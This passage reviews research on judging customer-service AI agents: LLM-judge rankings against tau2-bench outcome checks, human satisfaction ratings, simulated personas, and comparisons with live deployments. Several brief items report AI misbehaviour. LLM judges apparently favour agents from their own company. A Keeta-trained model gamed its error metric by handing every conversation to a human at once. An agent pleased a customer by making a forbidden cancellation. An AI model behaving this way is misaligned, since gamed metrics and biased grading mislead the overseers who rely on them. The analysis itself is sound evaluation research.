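### Ranking 25 agents

The study tested 13 models from six companies, most of them at two temperature settings, for a total of 25 configurations. They produced 3,691 episodes on retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then scored each episode from 1 to 7 in the role of an operations supervisor, who sees the tool calls and the customer's goal. They gave most weight to following the policy, then to resolving the task.

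Bodhwani and colleagues ranked the agents by average score and compared this ranking with the one by pass rate on the outcome check. The rank correlation was 0.94 for Opus 4.8, their main judge, and at least 0.84 for the other judges. It barely changed (0.93) when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. For Opus 4.8, the correlation was higher on retail tasks (0.95) than on airline tasks (0.80).

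In the complaint study by Ng and colleagues, too, the judges ranked the agents in broadly the same order, although some scored more generously than others. Kendall's W was 0.77, where 1 means that all rankings are identical.

The correlations in GAUGE are high in large part because the agents' pass rates varied so widely. The weakest agent passed 28% of its episodes and the strongest 87%, a difference that almost any sensible measure would detect. Opus 4.8, judging as a supervisor, ranked the worse agent higher in only 2 of the 211 pairs of agents whose pass rates differed by at least 10 points. Even a judge in the role of a shopper, who saw neither the tool calls nor the task, was wrong about only 10% of these pairs.

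### Choosing between two good agents

Two versions of the same agent usually differ much less in pass rate. In the 87 pairs whose pass rates differed by less than 10 points, Opus 4.8 preferred the agent with the lower pass rate 27 times (31%), compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The 95% interval is wide, from 12% to 50%, because the pairs reuse the same few models. Among the 11 strongest agents, no judge's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome check's ranking.

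The shopper judge did as well as the supervisor on the close pairs, with an error rate of 30%. Seeing the tool calls therefore gave the supervisor no visible advantage on these pairs, which are the kind of choice developers face most often.

These errors are less serious than they sound, because choosing the wrong agent from a close pair lowers task success by less than 10 points. Some may not be errors. With about 150 episodes per agent, a 5-point difference in pass rate is only about one standard error, so the outcome check may have ranked the wrong agent first. The supervisor also gives priority to the policy, and might reasonably prefer an agent that passes slightly less often but breaks fewer rules.

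Bodhwani and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement without running the outcome check each time. Averaging the four judges produced the same 27 errors. None of the 21 inexpensive signals they tried, including combinations of judges, beat the best single judge. They also reweighted the types of simulated customer to make the scores match human ratings better. This raised the correlation with the outcome check from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but the correlation fell to 0.68 on a type of customer they had left out.

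The only method that helped was declining to choose when the difference in judge scores was small enough to be chance. The error rate on the remaining pairs was 14.8%. Going by the published figures, that is 4 errors in 27 pairs, which is too small a sample to be confident of the improvement. A developer who gets no clear answer can still choose the cheaper version or try both with real customers.

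### Judges and agents from the same company

A judge may also favor agents built on models from its own company. GPT-5.5 generally graded about 0.8 points lower than Opus 4.8, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.67 points.

Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as self-preference by the Claude judges. But a GPT judge that underrated Claude agents would produce the same pattern, and comparing the two judges can't show which one is biased. Opus 4.8 also ranked three OpenAI agents above every Claude agent, even though Claude Opus 4.6 came first by pass rate and the two GPT-5.4 configurations came seventh and ninth.

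The bias matters most when an agent has to reach a fixed score before release, and Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds with a judge from a different company.

### Satisfying conversations that failed

Three lay readers rated 150 conversations (85 retail, 65 airline) to test whether satisfaction indicates success. They saw only the messages between the customer and the agent, not the tool calls or the outcome check's result. They were instructed to rate how the service felt and warned that "an agent can feel great yet not actually solve your problem".

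Opus 4.8's scores correlated with the readers' satisfaction ratings at 0.85, and GPT-5.5's at 0.83. The readers' ratings also correlated with each other at 0.85. A company that validates its judge against human ratings would probably be pleased with this result.

However, conversations with high ratings failed about as often as the rest. The readers gave 40 conversations at least 5 points out of 7, and 23 of these (57.5%) had failed the outcome check. Of the other 110, 63 (57.3%) had failed. The table compares the readers with judges in the two roles.

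| Conversations | Who was satisfied | Failures among satisfying conversations | Failures among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readers' 150 | Readers | 57.5% (23 of 40) | 57.3% |
| The readers' 150 | Opus 4.8 as shopper | 59.5% (50 of 84) | 57.3% |
| The readers' 150 | Opus 4.8 as supervisor | 47.6% (30 of 63) | 57.3% |
| All 25 agents | Shopper judge | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| All 25 agents | Supervisor judge | 20.0% (292 of 1,460) | 40.2% |

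Only 40 conversations were satisfying, so the 57.5% has a 95% interval from about 42% to 71%. The true failure rate for satisfying conversations could therefore be anywhere from about 18 points lower than for the others to 18 points higher. The correlation between satisfaction and success is better evidence because it uses all 150 ratings. It was −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely in this sample. The readers' ratings of helpfulness were no better at predicting success, with a correlation of −0.13.

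The sample was unusual, though. All 150 conversations came from 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had deliberately impaired four of these, for example by limiting the length of the agent's messages. The impaired configurations passed about 5% of their episodes, while the other eight passed about 65%. One impaired configuration stopped every conversation after six steps and never completed a task, yet readers gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7, higher than seven of the eight unimpaired configurations. Evidently, a conversation that breaks off while the agent is still being helpful can make a good impression.

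The 57.5% is close to the overall failure rate of the sample, which the researchers largely determined by choosing which conversations to include. It therefore doesn't estimate how often a real service has failed its satisfied customers.

The readers' 57.5% and the supervisor judge's 20.0% come from different conversations, so comparing them would also exaggerate the judge's advantage. On the readers' sample, the judge's figure was 47.6%, about 10 points below the overall failure rate. Among all 25 agents, the judge halved the failure rate.

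Other studies found much weaker agreement between people and judges on satisfaction than the 0.85 in GAUGE. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system the user would find more satisfying. They agreed with LLM judges 59% of the time and with each other only 47% of the time. Agreement was low partly because people called 22% of the comparisons a tie, which the judges rarely did. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports 76% to 92% agreement between an automatic evaluation and people on objective criteria, but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

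An LLM judge can also give scores that are far too high. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the user experience of retail and telecom voice agents about twice as high as people did.

### Hidden records or wrong expected outcomes?

The readers may have approved failed conversations because they could not see the company's records. In one retail episode from GAUGE, a customer named Yusuf Rossi asked to change all his pending t-shirt orders to the same color, size and style. The agent reported that both changes were complete, and the readers gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, and nothing in the conversation showed this.

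Seeing the tool calls isn't always enough to spot a failure. The supervisor judge saw them in Rossi's episode and still gave it 7 out of 7. To catch the failure, the judge had to notice a missing call, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues could also see the tool calls, but reported success in most of the failed episodes.

The readers may also have approved good work that the check marked as failed because its expected outcomes were wrong. τ²-bench kept many of the faulty tasks that the expert audits found. If the Amazon audit's estimates hold for the 150 conversations, about 26 of the 86 failures came from tasks that no agent could pass.

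Faulty tasks probably caused fewer failures than that, because the crippled configurations would have failed most tasks anyway. If each configuration makes up an equal share of the sample, the four crippled ones account for about 47 of the 86 failures. Correcting the expected outcomes would also turn some failures into successes among the conversations that readers disliked, so satisfaction might not become a better guide to success.

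People also overlook mistakes that are visible in the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues reanalyzed tutoring conversations from SimulatorArena, in which the user can see the whole solution. Of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended in a wrong answer. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player but gave a total of 165 instead of 330, and the user gave it 10 out of 10.

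Finally, the readers judged satisfaction, while the outcome check measured task success. An agent can please a customer by making a forbidden cancellation, as in Im's study, or annoy one by correctly refusing a request, so the two measures would differ to some extent even if the expected outcomes were perfect and the readers had complete information.

Readers in GAUGE couldn't see the agent's tool calls and were told to rate how the service felt. These two conditions probably explain more of the disagreement between readers and the outcome check than wrong expected outcomes do, but the design can't separate their effects. A better test would show the tool calls to half of the readers and ask every reader both how the service felt and whether the agent had completed the task. Bodhwani and colleagues make no claim about how well readers' answers about task completion would agree with the outcome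 check.

### Difficult customers

Satisfaction also depends on the customer's personality. Bodhwani and colleagues gave their simulated customers six personalities while keeping the facts of each request the same: cooperative, impatient and rude, distracted, anxious, terse, and skeptical. With these customers, the average success rate of the 12 Claude configurations on retail tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The ranking of the configurations changed less (rank correlation 0.83).

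The agents succeeded as often with anxious customers as with skeptical ones (a rate of 0.38 on a set that also included airline tasks), but the shopper judge's average satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A company comparing satisfaction scores over time could therefore mistake a change in its customers for a change in its agent.

The drop to 0.27 doesn't show how much worse an agent would do in real service. The researchers invented the personalities, and real customers would not be evenly divided among them. Some of the personalities also make the customer less competent. The distracted customer, for example, gives incomplete or slightly wrong answers, which can make a task fail even when the agent makes no mistake. The crippled configurations also lower the average.

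Doubling a simulated customer's impatience setting may change its behavior very little, or far more than the tester intended. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* describes a sales agent's simulated customers, which have adjustable personality traits. Some 41% of the combinations of trait and behavior showed a large effect, but only 19% showed a strong linear relationship.

### A free check for broken agents

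The software that runs a simulation already records whether each conversation finished normally. Across the 12 Claude configurations, this record had a correlation of 0.87 with success, slightly higher than the judge's 0.80. It costs nothing, whereas the judge costs $0.60 per decision, according to Bodhwani and colleagues.

The completion signal did well there because the researchers had impaired the agents in ways that cut conversations short. Among the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed episodes had finished normally, and the signal's correlation fell to 0.51, compared with 0.94 for the judge. The signal can help detect a broken setting, such as a message limit that cuts off tool calls, but not an agent that changes the wrong order and then finishes the conversation normally.

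### Do simulated scores predict live results?

GAUGE took place entirely in simulation, so it can't show whether a higher score leads to better service for real customers. A few companies have published comparisons with live results, but most cover only a handful of versions.

Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, report that 46% of 302 simulated conversations about order status at the food delivery company ended in escalation, meaning a transfer to a human employee, compared with 44% of 175 real ones. With samples of this size, the true rates could differ by about 10 points. The comparison also covers only one feature and one version of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether simulation would identify the better of two versions.

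*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of an agent that helps customers of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, track and replace their cards. The same LLM judge graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version. The average failure rates in real and simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.74. The simulations ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A random order of four versions would do at least this well about one time in six. With a simpler simulated customer, the version that was best in live service ranked last.

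This comparison tests whether simulated conversations lead to the same judge scores as real ones, not whether the scores predict what customers do. Nubank also ran two live experiments with agents it had selected in simulation. Compared with the old agent, a new agent for a wider range of card requests raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised a customer recommendation score, which can range from −100 to 100, by 37 points. Later, switching this agent to a different model raised the share by another 8.8 points without significantly changing the recommendation score.

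These are real improvements, but they don't show that simulation chose the best candidate, because the rejected candidates never served customers. Releasing a few of them to a small share of customers would have shown whether they were worse.

Nubank's broader comparison in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* links judge scores to customers' reactions. Versions of the card delivery agent with fewer failures in offline tests generally had higher recommendation scores and more customers who didn't need a human. The two versions that improved most offline (by about 20 to 25 points) raised the recommendation score by about 37 points over the original, while a version with almost no offline improvement hardly changed it. But the offline tests could use real conversations, simulated ones or both, so the result is stronger evidence for the LLM judges than for the simulated customers.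 The later versions also had more tools, which could have improved both the offline results and customers' reactions.

The most detailed comparison comes from Keeta, the international delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trained six successive versions of a customer service model to replace GPT-5.4. Keeta ran each version through 559 simulated cases, then used an LLM-based inspection to find errors in the conversations. In live service, it split customers between each version and GPT-5.4 and compared the share of ratings with four or five stars.

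| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated cases with confirmed errors | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |

V1 did slightly better than V0 in simulation but worse in live service, where each version was compared with GPT-5.4. V5 had the best live result, although three earlier versions had passed more simulated cases. Across the six versions, the correlation with live satisfaction is about 0.5 for the simulated pass rate and 0.7 for Keeta's combined score, which gives equal weight to passed cases and the absence of errors. With only six versions, either correlation could be due to chance, and the early versions received few customer ratings. Jiang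 and colleagues say that a simulation result does not carry over to satisfaction in live service, so they also compare each version with GPT-5.4 online.

Keeta also shows the danger of choosing an agent by a single score. Another training method produced a model that handed conversations to a human at the first turn. It therefore had few chances to make mistakes, and the inspection found errors in only 1.9% of cases, slightly fewer than for V5. But the model passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases.

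None of these companies reports whether simulated scores predict repeat contacts, which could reveal problems that a satisfied customer discovers only later. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) found that when a session ended with a failed response, the user repeated the request in the next session in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a successful response. However, the agent in that study answers business questions, and its users were not simulated.

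Users came back within a week more often after a failure (79%) than after a success (60%), because many of them had to try again. When Ren and Ahn excluded repeated requests, the return rate was no longer higher after a failure. A company that counts every return as a sign of satisfaction could therefore overrate an agent that often fails.
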